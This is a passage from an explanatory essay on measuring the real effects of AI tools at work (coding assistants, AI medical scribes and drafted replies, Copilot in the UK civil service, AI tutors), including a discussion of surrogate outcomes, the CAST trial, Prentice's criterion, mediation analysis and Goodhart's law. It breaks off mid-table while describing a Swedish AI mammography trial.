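AI models have become much better at coding since then. METR measures their ability by the length of task they complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), is now up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. A developer who can hand over a day's work is in a very different position from the 16 developers in the first trial, so the 19 percent slowdown is not a sound basis for predicting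 the effect of current tools.

Faster individual coding doesn't guarantee that a team delivers more. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites activity data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than those gains.

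Bugs per developer could rise simply because each developer produces more code. A rise in incidents per pull request is harder to explain that way, since the measure already accounts for the number of changes, though each change may also have become larger. The data can't show what would have happened without AI, but they suggest that some of the time a programmer saves becomes work for whoever reviews the code, much as a longer clinical note becomes work for the next doctor.

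### Drafted replies to patients' messages

Patients increasingly write to their doctors through online portals, but few clinics schedule time for answering them. Some health systems therefore added a language model to the electronic record that drafts a reply for the clinician to edit or ignore. They hoped clinicians would spend less time on their inboxes.

Patricia Garcia and colleagues at Stanford tested AI-drafted replies to patient messages for five weeks in the summer of 2023. HealthDay's *AI-Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages Are Feasible, Usable* (2024) reports that the 162 primary care and gastroenterology clinicians in the analysis used the drafts for an average of 20 percent of their replies. The time they spent reading messages, writing replies and completing them did not change from the period before the pilot. The primary outcome was the share of replies that used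 a draft, so the pilot could meet its main aim without saving time.

The questionnaire scores did improve. Among the 73 clinicians who answered both before and after, the average task load score fell from 61.3 to 47.3, and work exhaustion fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that exhaustion fell "by a third", but it fell by a third of a point, or 17 percent.

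That is almost exactly the improvement that DAX users showed relative to a control group in the UCLA scribe trial. The Stanford study had no control group, though, and its clinicians did not use four out of five drafts. A tool that people use so rarely is unlikely to account for all of that change. A draft may help a clinician get started even if they keep none of its text, but expectations probably contributed too. Missing answers might also have contributed, since fewer than half of the clinicians completed both surveys.

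At UC San Diego Health, another early adopter, a 2024 study found that clinicians with AI drafts spent significantly longer reading and no less time replying. Their replies were also about 18 percent longer (interval 10 to 26 percent). Clinicians now have to read both the patient's message and the draft, which could easily use up the time saved on typing. The San Diego clinicians saw some value in the drafts, but whether patients did remains unknown because the researchers left patients' experience to later studies.

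Unused drafts also take time. If a clinician needs five seconds to glance at a draft and reject it, and rejects four drafts for every one used, the used draft has to save more than 20 seconds for the clinician to save any time overall.

Later evidence is slightly more favourable. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* describes a study of more than 55,000 patient messages between October 2023 and August 2024. Clinicians again used the drafts about 20 percent of the time, and response times fell by 7 percent. If the 7 percent applies only to replies that began from a draft, the reduction across all messages is about 1.4 percent. Clinicians also chose which drafts to use, and may have chosen those for the easiest questions.

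### Copilot in the British civil service

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. In late 2024, the UK Government gave it to 20,000 government employees for its *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*. They said it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day (Werner, 2025, *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*).

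Twenty-six minutes is about 6 percent of a 7.4-hour working day. Over 225 working days it would come to roughly 97 hours, or 13 full days, for each person with a licence. But staff estimated the figure themselves, by imagining how long a day's emails and documents would have taken without Copilot. METR's developers got the same kind of judgment wrong. Civil servants may be better at it, since summarising a long document is a more familiar job than fixing an unfamiliar bug, but the 26-minute figure gives no way to check this.

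The Department for Business and Trade, one of the participating organisations, ran its own evaluation. It gave 1,000 Microsoft 365 Copilot licences to UK staff for three months (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025, *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report*). The department aimed for a representative group, but about 70 percent of licence holders were volunteers and only 30 percent were picked at random. About 300 agreed to let the evaluators analyse their data (Computing, *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*).

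The evaluators found small time savings on most individual tasks, with the largest on writing. Copilot cut the average time to prepare slides by more than seven minutes, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. Scheduling and making images took longer with Copilot. According to the Department for Business and Trade, this was mainly because the output was poor or staff did the task only because they had the tool. Someone might, for instance, make a picture for a slide that would otherwise have had none.

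Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) quotes the department's conclusion that it "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity". A control group without Copilot had not noticed any improvement among colleagues who had it, but this is weak evidence because few people would notice a colleague finishing a report 20 minutes sooner. A three-month pilot with 300 consenting participants could also miss a modest gain in output, so the evaluation is better read as inconclusive than as ruling out a benefit.

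The two findings are compatible, because staff may well have saved minutes on particular documents without the department producing more. To judge whether Copilot is worth its licence fee, ministers need to know what staff did with the time they saved, which the 26-minute average doesn't measure.

### Reported savings and Danish payrolls

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) checked workers' reports against employers' records of their monthly pay and hours. They surveyed Danes in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, including software developers, teachers, journalists and office clerks. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces responded to the latest round, in late 2024. Because Statistics Denmark sent the invitations, the researchers could link each person's answers to these records in government registers.

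Where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided a company version and trained people to use it, 28 percent of workers used a chatbot daily and 19 percent said it saved them more than an hour a day. Average time savings were much lower. An earlier version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), put them at 3 percent, about half of what the British figure implies.

When researchers compared changes over time, they found that chatbots had close to no effect on earnings and recorded hours, and they ruled out average effects above 2 percent. This held even for daily users and for people who reported saving more than an hour a day. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots did earn about 9 percent more than comparable non-users without that encouragement, but the whole difference already existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

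If employers had passed the full 3 percent time saving on as higher pay, this analysis would have detected it. It would have missed a 1 percent gain, although according to the earlier version, the estimates there were precise enough to rule out any larger gain.

The null result is weaker evidence about time than about pay. Recorded hours for salaried staff probably follow the contract closely, so a clerk who finishes a letter early still has the same hours on the register. Of the chatbot users, 85 percent said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took extra breaks or leisure. The savings could therefore be real without appearing in payroll records. Humlum and Vestergaard also consider whether workers overestimate the benefit, citing the METR trial, but they doubt that this is the full explanation because the same workers correctly said that chatbots had not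 changed their pay.

Workers can check their pay on a payslip, but they have no record of how long a task would have taken without a chatbot. That may be why they judged their pay much more accurately than the time a chatbot saved them.

Chatbots changed what people worked on. Roughly 17 percent of users at workplaces with chatbot initiatives had taken on new tasks because of AI, compared with 8 percent at workplaces without them. About 35 percent of the new AI-related work was reviewing AI output or handling ethics and compliance. Teachers described detecting homework that students had produced with AI, and 10 percent of teachers who had never used a chatbot still reported extra work because of AI. A survey limited to users' time savings would leave those teachers out.

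Chatbot users also moved into new occupations more often than non-users, and the jobs they moved to tended to pay better, but too few made such a move to change the average. The records stop in December 2024, so they don't cover the much stronger tools that workers have had since.

### A university tutor that few students opened

The stated benefit of an AI tutor is better learning at a small fraction of the cost of a human tutor. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) tested one with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025, in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*. They grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would have the tutor on their course website. The tutor used GPT-4o and drew its answers from materials the instructor selected.

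Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would take a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, the drop was 0.29 standard deviations and was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues), a conference version of the paper, gives both figures in its abstract, while the working paper's abstract gives only the larger one.

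Students with access also took part less in online course activities such as quizzes, discussions and assignments (by 0.90 standard deviations) and visited the course site on fewer days. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tutor may have replaced some of the work through which students learn. Students asked for information, explanations or solutions in 73.8 percent of their requests, and for feedback on their own work in only 0.7 percent.

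The difficulty is that only about 15 percent of students with access opened the tutor even once, a figure from the original study that Bartanen (2026) cites in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* About 40 percent of those who opened it had a single session. If the whole effect on grades came through the students who opened the tutor, they would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1 percent. The same calculation for participation gives a drop of 6 standard deviations, which isn't credible.

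So either the tutor affected students who never opened it, or something else lowered the grades. Announcing an official AI tool might have encouraged students to use other chatbots, and the researchers do advise readers to consider the wider AI environment. Differences between instructors are at least as likely an explanation. With only 30 instructors, a few strict graders in one group could shift its average, and students whose instructor set fewer online quizzes would look less engaged in the data. Random assignment means such imbalances arise only by chance, but they can still occur in groups this small.

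Bartanen also questions whether the software was a tutor. It had a mode that guided students towards an answer, but by default it gave them the answer, and only two instructors had the guiding mode on at the end of term. The trial is fair evidence that adding a chatbot to a course website does not by itself improve grades, but weak evidence that AI tutoring harms them.

Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, compares the trial with another study by the same researcher, in which a little AI-supported maths practice seemed to help struggling middle schoolers.

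### Tennessee, where the tutor was one click away

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a longer trial, over two school years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students who were behind in maths already attended daily remedial sessions. In randomly chosen grades, those sessions switched to Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo available beside each exercise. Khanmigo asks questions and gives hints but doesn't give the answer. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which in most schools included some practice software without a conversational tutor.

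The programme raised maths scores modestly, by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The researchers estimate a gain of 0.14 for a student who took part for the whole second year. Good human tutoring achieves about 0.3 but costs up to several thousand dollars per student per year, compared with roughly $15 for this programme.

Khanmigo, the AI tutor, probably contributed little to the gains. The gains were close to what earlier research predicts for the same amount of Khan Academy practice without AI, and students in the programme practised about 30 minutes more on the site each week. Although 96 percent of them tried Khanmigo at least once, the median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days, and messaged it in only 17 percent of the sessions where they got something wrong. Most messages were a word or two, or a click on a suggested prompt. Only 14.5 percent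 contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

In January 2026 Khan Academy set the tutor to open automatically on the exercise page, but the share of sessions in which students wrote to it did not detectably change. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen student could already use the technology as a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way".

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy founder Sal Khan chose to "anchor on" the 0.14 figure. That is a legitimate estimate of the effect of a year of full participation in the programme, but not of what the AI adds. A district that expects some students to miss sessions or leave the programme should plan on 0.06 to 0.08.

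Younger children used AI tutors even less. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two randomized trials of an AI reading platform in elementary schools. Although the schools had set aside time for the platform, nearly half of the pupils who worked on their own never used it, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. Adding a human tutor to encourage pupils raised usage by one to four minutes a week but did not improve achievement.

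Teachers also use AI, usually to save time on their own work. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes one of the first randomized trials of this use, which found that students in AI-assisted classes felt less motivated and rated the classes as less interesting, less enjoyable and less important. A school that asked only its teachers would have judged the AI a success and missed these effects on students.

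### What recurs, and where the gain appeared

In all these settings except tutoring, AI reduced the work of producing material but added the work of checking it. Programmers reviewed suggestions, clinicians read drafts, civil servants corrected slides and Danish workers took on quality control. People seem to notice the reduction in typing more readily than the added reading, which would help explain why they tend to overestimate the time saved.

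The checking explanation does not fit the tutors, because students mostly ignored them. Clinicians also ignored most drafted replies. Low use makes both benefits and harms harder to detect. The Stanford and Tennessee results fit either a tool that would help a great deal if people used it or one that people avoid because it doesn't help them. Measuring uptake can't distinguish between these possibilities, but an experiment that required some people to use the tool could.

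Estimates of benefit were generally highest when they came from asking users and lowest when they came from comparing users with others. METR's later experiment is a reason not to treat this as a rule, because its comparison probably understated the benefit.

AI has also delivered the promised gain. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) tested AI tools that university instructors had designed. The researchers measured learning mainly with supervised pen-and-paper exams, taken without AI, and compared each class's change from its past results with the change in control classes. Students in the AI classes scored 0.32 standard deviations higher (interval 0.06 to 0.59), enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile.

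A smaller trial in British schools found a gain of the same size. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared pupils revising for GCSE science, national exams taken at about 16, with and without an AI tutor called Medly. The result is less certain because 31 percent of the 929 pupils who took the first test did not take the second, and more dropped out of the control group than the Medly group.

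| Trial | What it measured | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, same-course sections | Final course grades | −0.37 |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Standard maths test | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* | Science test after revision | +0.33 (0.18 to 0.48) |
| *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* | Mostly supervised exams | +0.32 (0.06 to 0.59) |

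The most useful contrast in the table is between the two university trials. In Maryland, instructors received a ready-made chatbot and mostly left it on its default setting, while in the 19-university trial they built AI exercises for their own courses. Tailoring the exercises to the course may be why they worked, but designing one also requires an instructor to think hard about what students find difficult, which could improve teaching even without AI. A trial in which the control instructors put the same effort into redesigning their courses without AI would show how much of the 0.32 comes from the software.

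## Why a proxy can improve while the goal does not

In METR's first trial, programmers who could use AI wrote more lines of code but took longer to finish their tasks, so counting lines would have shown a gain. Medical statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1980s, because drug trials often replace a slow outcome, such as death, with a quick one, such as blood pressure. They call these proxies surrogates, and their theory also applies to the time clinicians spend on notes.

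### Fewer irregular heartbeats, more deaths

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. By the late 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats, but nobody knew whether the drugs also prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

The researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients and kept the 1,727 whose extra beats disappeared or became much rarer, according to *Preliminary report* (1989), the trial's first published results. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo, so the drugs had already improved the proxy for everyone in the comparison.

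Among patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the three drugs, 56 of 730 died over an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

Fainting, heart failure and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so tracking them would not have revealed the harm either. The researchers could not explain how the drugs caused the deaths. Extra beats may be mainly a sign of a damaged heart, in which case suppressing them would do little good. That would explain a lack of benefit but not the additional deaths, so the drugs must also have done harm that didn't show up in the count of extra beats.

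### Prentice's criterion

In the same year, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for surrogates. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined a surrogate as a measure for which a test of "the treatment has no effect" is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. To make this checkable, he required that once the surrogate is known, the treatment tells you nothing more about the true outcome. For a true outcome Y, a surrogate S and a treatment X, that is

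P(Y | S, X) = P(Y | S),

where the bar means "given". Prentice wrote the criterion for outcomes that happen at a particular time, such as death, as λ_T(t; S(t), x) = λ_T(t; S(t)). Here λ_T is the rate of the outcome at time t, S(t) is the surrogate's history up to then, and x is the treatment. He also required the surrogate to predict the outcome, since otherwise a treatment could change it without any consequence.

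The reasoning is easiest to follow in the simpler notation. The chance of the outcome under a treatment is an average over the levels of the surrogate:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | S = s, X) × P(S = s | X), summed over every level s.

If the criterion holds, X drops out of the first factor, so the treatment can affect the outcome only by changing how many people are at each level of the surrogate.

The CAST drugs violated the criterion. If fewer extra beats had meant a lower risk of death, and patients with equally few extra beats had died at the same rate on the drugs as on placebo, the drug group would have had fewer deaths than the placebo group, but it had more than twice as many.

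Suppose two doctors each spend six minutes on a note, one typing it and the other correcting an AI scribe's draft. Time in notes meets Prentice's criterion as a surrogate for exhaustion only if such doctors are, on average, equally exhausted. That seems unlikely, because many users describe editing a draft as less tiring than writing from memory.

A surrogate can be valid for one comparison but not for another. Prentice's example is smoking history, which might stand in for lung cancer in a comparison of programmes that teach people not to smoke, but not in a comparison of drugs meant to prevent the cancer. Similarly, time in notes could be a reasonable way to compare two sets of note templates but a poor way to evaluate a scribe, because a scribe changes what doctors do during the time they spend on notes.

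Prentice uses trials of breast cancer screening to show how hard the criterion is to meet. Researchers hoped to count advanced cancers in these trials instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out almost never kill, but narrow enough that, once a woman has an advanced cancer, her earlier screening makes no further difference to her survival. Broadening the definition to meet the first requirement makes the second harder to meet.

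Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates for this reason, and cited a large heart-disease trial in which lower blood pressure, less smoking and lower cholesterol did not bring the expected fall in deaths. Molenberghs et al. (2002) add that his criterion is hard to verify and matches his definition of a surrogate only for yes-or-no measures. Even when the criterion is met, it doesn't show how much benefit to expect from a given change in the surrogate.

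### Effects by another route

Prentice's criterion allows a treatment to affect the goal only through the proxy. Mediation analysis drops that restriction and divides the total effect into parts. In the simplest case,

total effect = (a × b) + c,

where a is the treatment's effect on the proxy, b is the effect of one unit of the proxy on the goal, and c is the effect by all other routes. In this model, Prentice's criterion requires c to be zero.

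Suppose a clinic wants fewer serious treatment mistakes. Without a scribe, its doctors type for 10 minutes per note and make 20 such mistakes per 1,000 visits. Typing tires them, so each minute less per note prevents one mistake per 1,000 visits. A scribe cuts typing by 4 minutes per note, which prevents 4 mistakes, but the doctors check its drafts less carefully than they wrote their own notes, which adds 6. Mistakes rise from 20 to 22 per 1,000 visits even though typing time falls to 6 minutes per note.

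| Typing time per note | Mistakes per 1,000 visits without a scribe | Mistakes per 1,000 visits with a scribe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20 | 26 |
| 6 minutes | 16 | 22 |

Less typing goes with fewer mistakes in both columns, so a researcher who studied either group alone would conclude that typing time was a good proxy. But adopting the scribe moves the clinic from the top left of the table to the bottom right. At any given typing time, the scribe adds 6 mistakes, so typing time fails Prentice's criterion.

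If less careful checking added only 3 mistakes, the net change would be one fewer mistake. Judging by typing time, the clinic would then be right that the tool helps but would overestimate the benefit fourfold. Typing time is the same in both cases, so the clinic can't find out which one it is in by timing the doctors more precisely.

The simple sum is exact in linear systems, where a minute saved is worth the same whatever else changes. Pearl (2011), in *The Mediation Formula*, gives an invented drug trial in which the sum is not exact. The drug raises recovery by 46 points, from 24 to 70 percent. It also raises the share of patients with a certain enzyme from 40 to 75 percent, and the enzyme helps far more when patients take the drug.

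Raising the enzyme to that level without giving the drug would add 3.5 points, and giving the drug while holding the enzyme at its old level would add 32. The remaining 10.5 points appear only when both change. The enzyme therefore accounts for 8 percent of the gain if we count only what it achieves alone, and 30 percent if we count everything patients would lose without its increase. With a scribe, saved minutes might help only the doctors who also trust the drafts, and a study of either factor alone would then miss most of the benefit.

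A randomized trial of a scribe measures a directly but not b, because it randomizes who gets the scribe but not how long each doctor then spends on notes. Without b, nobody can work out c. Doctors who spend less time on notes may have simpler patients, which would also make their day easier. Pearl's method can adjust for such factors if the researchers have measured them.

### The surrogate paradox

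In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate, and better surrogate values are associated with better outcomes, but the treatment still makes the outcome worse, as in the clinic example above. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that this can happen even when the surrogate has a positive average causal effect on the outcome, so proving that a proxy affects the outcome does not rule out the paradox.

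*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele proposed for judging the risk that a surrogate will mislead. Might the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate? Might something else, such as how ill the patients are, explain why the surrogate and the outcome are correlated? Might the treatment change the surrogate in one group of people while the outcome depends on the surrogate in another?

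Average note time can improve while average exhaustion gets worse, even if the scribe affects exhaustion only through time. Suppose ten doctors who spend the same time on notes receive a scribe. Eight save 5 minutes a day, and two lose 10 because the software transcribes their patients' accents poorly, so the average doctor saves 2 minutes. But the eight already went home on time and hardly notice, while the two were already struggling and become exhausted enough to raise the average.

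*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. First, a better surrogate value must never go with a worse outcome, among either treated or untreated people. Second, the treatment must shift the whole range of surrogate values in the right direction, not just the average. This condition does not hold for the ten doctors. Third, among people with the same surrogate value, treated people must do at least as well as untreated people. This condition does not hold in the clinic with more mistakes.

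That last condition is easier to meet than Prentice's criterion, because it allows the tool to affect the goal in other ways as long as they do no harm. Time in notes would not have to capture everything a scribe does. But researchers can check the condition directly only with data on the goal, which they used a proxy to avoid collecting.

A favourable average can hide harm to some individuals. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work on estimating how many people could be harmed in such cases.

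### Comparing effects across trials

Another approach is to check whether effects on the proxy predicted effects on the goal in past trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this trial-level surrogacy from individual-level surrogacy, which means only that people who do better on the proxy also tend to do better on the goal.

To measure trial-level surrogacy, researchers plot each randomized comparison as one point, with the effect on the proxy on one axis and the effect on the goal on the other. R² is then the share of the variation in the effects on the goal that the effects on the proxy can predict, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Buyse and colleagues report these examples from cancer research.

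| Setting | Proxy | Goal | Trials | R² (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, drugs before surgery | No cancer left at surgery | Survival without relapse | 12 | 0.03 (0 to 0.25) |
| HER2-positive breast cancer, drugs after surgery | Disease-free survival | Overall survival | 8 | 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00) |
| Advanced colorectal cancer, earlier analysis | Survival without progression | Overall survival | 10 | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.00) |
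| Advanced colorectal cancer, later analysis | Survival without progression | Overall survival | 22 | 0.46 (0.24 to 0.68) |

In the trials of drugs given before breast cancer surgery, patients with no cancer left at surgery had less than half the risk of relapse or death of other patients at any given time. But how much a new treatment increased the number of such patients barely predicted whether it prevented relapses. Patients with milder disease tend to do well on both measures whatever treatment they receive, which is enough to produce the link between the two measures in individual patients.

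Doctors can also weaken a proxy by acting on it. If they give more aggressive treatment to patients who still have cancer at surgery, those patients may catch up, and the original treatment's advantage disappears. Similarly, a hospital manager who sees note time fall and adds appointments could erase a scribe's effect on exhaustion.

The colorectal results show that a proxy can become less useful. Progression-free survival predicted overall survival well when patients had few treatment options after their cancer progressed. Once they had more, what happened before progression mattered less to overall survival.

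Proxies can miss real benefits as well as harms. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes*, an article in *JAMA*, discusses checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack cancer. The drugs' effects on the proxy, survival without progression, correlated only modestly with their effects on overall survival (0.42, interval 0.04 to 0.81), apparently because the proxy was insensitive to longer-term benefits.

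The UCLA trial of scribes may be a similar case. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, DAX and Nabla improved well-being by about the same amount, although only Nabla clearly cut note time. If the scribes had helped only by saving time, and in proportion to the time saved, DAX should have achieved about a fifth of Nabla's gain, but it did at least as well on all three questionnaires. Relief at not having to remember the visit could explain this, as could the pleasure of getting a new tool.

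Two products are very little evidence, however. A straight line passes through any two points, so their R² would be 1 even if note time and well-being were unrelated. DAX's true effect on time could also be about as large as Nabla's, in which case there is no difference to explain. Both comparisons use the same control group, so if its physicians had an unusually bad December, both products would appear to improve well-being.

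The Wisconsin trial adds a third data point. Consultant360 reports that note time, exhaustion and disengagement all fell. But the trial measured time per day, not per note, so plotting its result on the same graph takes some guesswork. Even with 11 treatment comparisons for HER2-positive breast cancer, Buyse and colleagues had an interval that ran from 0.67 to 1.00.

### Bad measurement, the wrong measure and Goodhart's law

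A proxy can mislead because it is measured badly, as when health record logs miss time spent reading a draft. A better method, such as having an observer time the work with a stopwatch, fixes this.

A measure can be accurate but have little to do with the goal, as with lines of code, which are easy to count exactly. Better instruments don't help in that case, and the remedy is to measure something else. Fuller clinical notes don't necessarily mean better care either. In the Massachusetts check-ups, notes that recorded more psychiatric symptoms came with fewer depression codes.

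In other cases, a proxy tracks the goal until people start trying to improve the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a pattern in data is likely to break down when someone uses it to control people's behaviour. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens.

The regressional variant comes from noise. A hospital that pilots ten scribes and buys the one with the best result is partly choosing the luckiest. Suppose the ten save 20 seconds per note on average, and half of the variation in the pilot results is chance. If the winner appears to save 60 seconds, its real saving is probably nearer 40. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because a buyer can make that correction. The winner is still the best choice on the evidence, but the buyer should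 expect it to save less time than it did in the pilot.

Extremal failures happen when people push a measure beyond the range where they learned what it indicates. Cutting the time spent on a note from eight minutes to six may do no harm, but cutting it to 20 seconds means nobody has read the draft.

In the causal variant, someone changes the measure without changing the conditions that used to produce it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who alters grades, which doesn't improve learning. Before scribes, a short note time often meant a simple case or a well-organised doctor. Software that types the note shortens the time without making the case simpler or the doctor better organised.

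The adversarial variant involves other people with goals of their own. Clinicians whose managers judge them on note time could sign drafts unread, or correct them in an app that the health record doesn't log. A vendor whose contract rewards fewer logged minutes could design its product to move work into such an app. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a story from colonial India, possibly a legend, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

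*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a blog post, disputes this classification, arguing that "adversarial" is too broad and that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. In the regressional case, an evaluator chooses a tool that scored well partly by luck. This can happen even if nobody reacts to the measure, so it is closer to bad measurement. A second pilot would expose that error, but it would not expose clinicians who had learned to sign notes faster, since they would do it again.

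*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. The paper proves that the result depends on the distribution of the gap between measure and goal. Harm is more likely when the gap has a long tail, so that it is usually small but occasionally very large. Unread notes may follow this pattern, since most are fine but a few contain an invented allergy.

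There is little evidence yet on whether note time has begun to fail in this way. Most scribe studies followed pilot volunteers, who had little reason to manipulate their logs. Pressure to do so would come later, if managers or contracts set targets for note time.

### Why researchers use proxies anyway

The outcomes people care about are often too slow or too rare to study directly. In HER2-positive breast cancer, Buyse and colleagues estimate that it takes about 13 years for 20 percent of patients to die, but six years for 20 percent to relapse or die. A validated proxy could roughly halve the time a trial takes to produce a result, and patients would get a good drug years earlier.

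Hospitals face the same difficulty with scribes. Suppose 6 percent of physicians leave each year and a scribe reduces that to 5 percent, a valuable effect. A one-year trial would need about 8,000 physicians in each group to have a good chance of detecting it, and the UCLA trial had about 80. The time physicians spent on notes differed between the groups within two months. The logs that record this time also cover every physician in the trial, whereas in some of the surveys most people did not respond.

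Note time is sometimes the goal itself rather than a proxy for it. A physician who wants to finish notes sooner and gets home eight minutes earlier has received the benefit, provided the time log is accurate and the work hasn't moved elsewhere.

Regulators can accept a promising but unproven proxy provisionally. According to Buyse and colleagues, the US Food and Drug Administration will grant accelerated approval to a breast cancer drug that leaves more patients with no cancer at surgery, despite the R² of 0.03, but requires evidence of long-term benefit before full approval. They consider this approach defensible for patient care but statistically ambiguous.

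Nobody has yet validated note time as a proxy for burnout by comparing the two across randomized trials. That would take perhaps ten or more trials that reported both measures in the same units, and only a few randomized trials of scribes exist.

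## Choosing outcome measures for an AI tool

Without a validated proxy for burnout, a hospital testing a scribe has to measure more than time. It can first write down the claimed benefit and list every way the tool could affect clinicians, patients or payers. It can then pick a primary outcome close to the goal, add a balancing measure for each other effect on the list, and register everything with the analysis plan before the results come in.

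### From a claim to a list of measures

"The scribe saves time" is too vague to test, because a hospital that tracks enough kinds of time will usually find one that fell. A testable claim names the people, the comparison, the measure, the period and the size of effect that would justify the cost. For example, a hospital could predict that clinicians offered the scribe will score at least 0.2 points lower on work exhaustion after six months than clinicians still waiting for it. Because this claim covers everyone offered the scribe, the hospital has to analyze the results by intention to treat and can't later leave out clinicians who stopped using it.

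The list of possible effects should include those the vendor doesn't mention. For scribes, Ekstrom starts from two changes, a recording device in the room and an automatic draft of the note. Patients may hold back when they are recorded. Doctors may show less empathy because nobody needs to document it, or they may listen better because they aren't typing. The draft changes both the note and the work of reviewing it.

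| What the scribe could change | Possible measure | Source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Typing and reading | Note time, with a stopwatch check on some visits | Record logs, observers |
| The effort of remembering the visit | Work exhaustion score | Staff survey |
| What patients and doctors say to each other | Patients' ratings of communication | Patient survey |
| What the signed note contains | Errors and omissions, checked against a recording | Audit |
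| The price of the visit | Coding intensity | Billing records |
| Who gets treated | Prescriptions and referrals per visit | Health record |
| How many patients the clinic books | Visits per week | Scheduling system |

The best primary outcome depends on why the hospital wants the tool. A hospital worried about burnout should choose the exhaustion score, and one that wants more appointments should count visits. The other outcomes in the table become balancing measures. Each needs a limit set in advance, such as the largest fall in treatment the hospital would accept. Otherwise, people can argue afterwards that any harm was small.

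The University of Wisconsin team chose clinicians' well-being as its primary outcome. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations*, the trial's protocol, contrasts this choice with "loosely defined metrics, such as time savings". The health system already surveyed staff with the Professional Fulfillment Index. The researchers used 1,091 answers from 2023 to see how much scores normally varied, and calculated that 66 clinicians would give a 90 percent chance of detecting an improvement of 0.44 standard deviations.

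Afshar and Baumann later put the trial's chance of detecting an effect at 85 percent, down from 90 percent in the earlier calculation. By then the trial had two primary outcomes, each with a significance threshold of 0.025. If the earlier calculation used the usual 0.05, the stricter threshold alone would lower the chance to about 84 percent. Adding a second primary outcome in this way therefore makes a trial less likely to detect an effect on either one.

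### A screening trial with its outcomes in order

A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening shows how to combine a quick measure with a slow one. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and only those scoring 10 went to two radiologists. The stated benefit was less reading for radiologists, and the main danger was missed cancers.

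The primary outcome in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) was the rate of interval cancers, not workload or the number of cancers found at screening. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one.

| Outcome | Role | Women covered | With AI | Without AI |
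|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | Secondary | First 80,000 | 46,345 | 83,231 |
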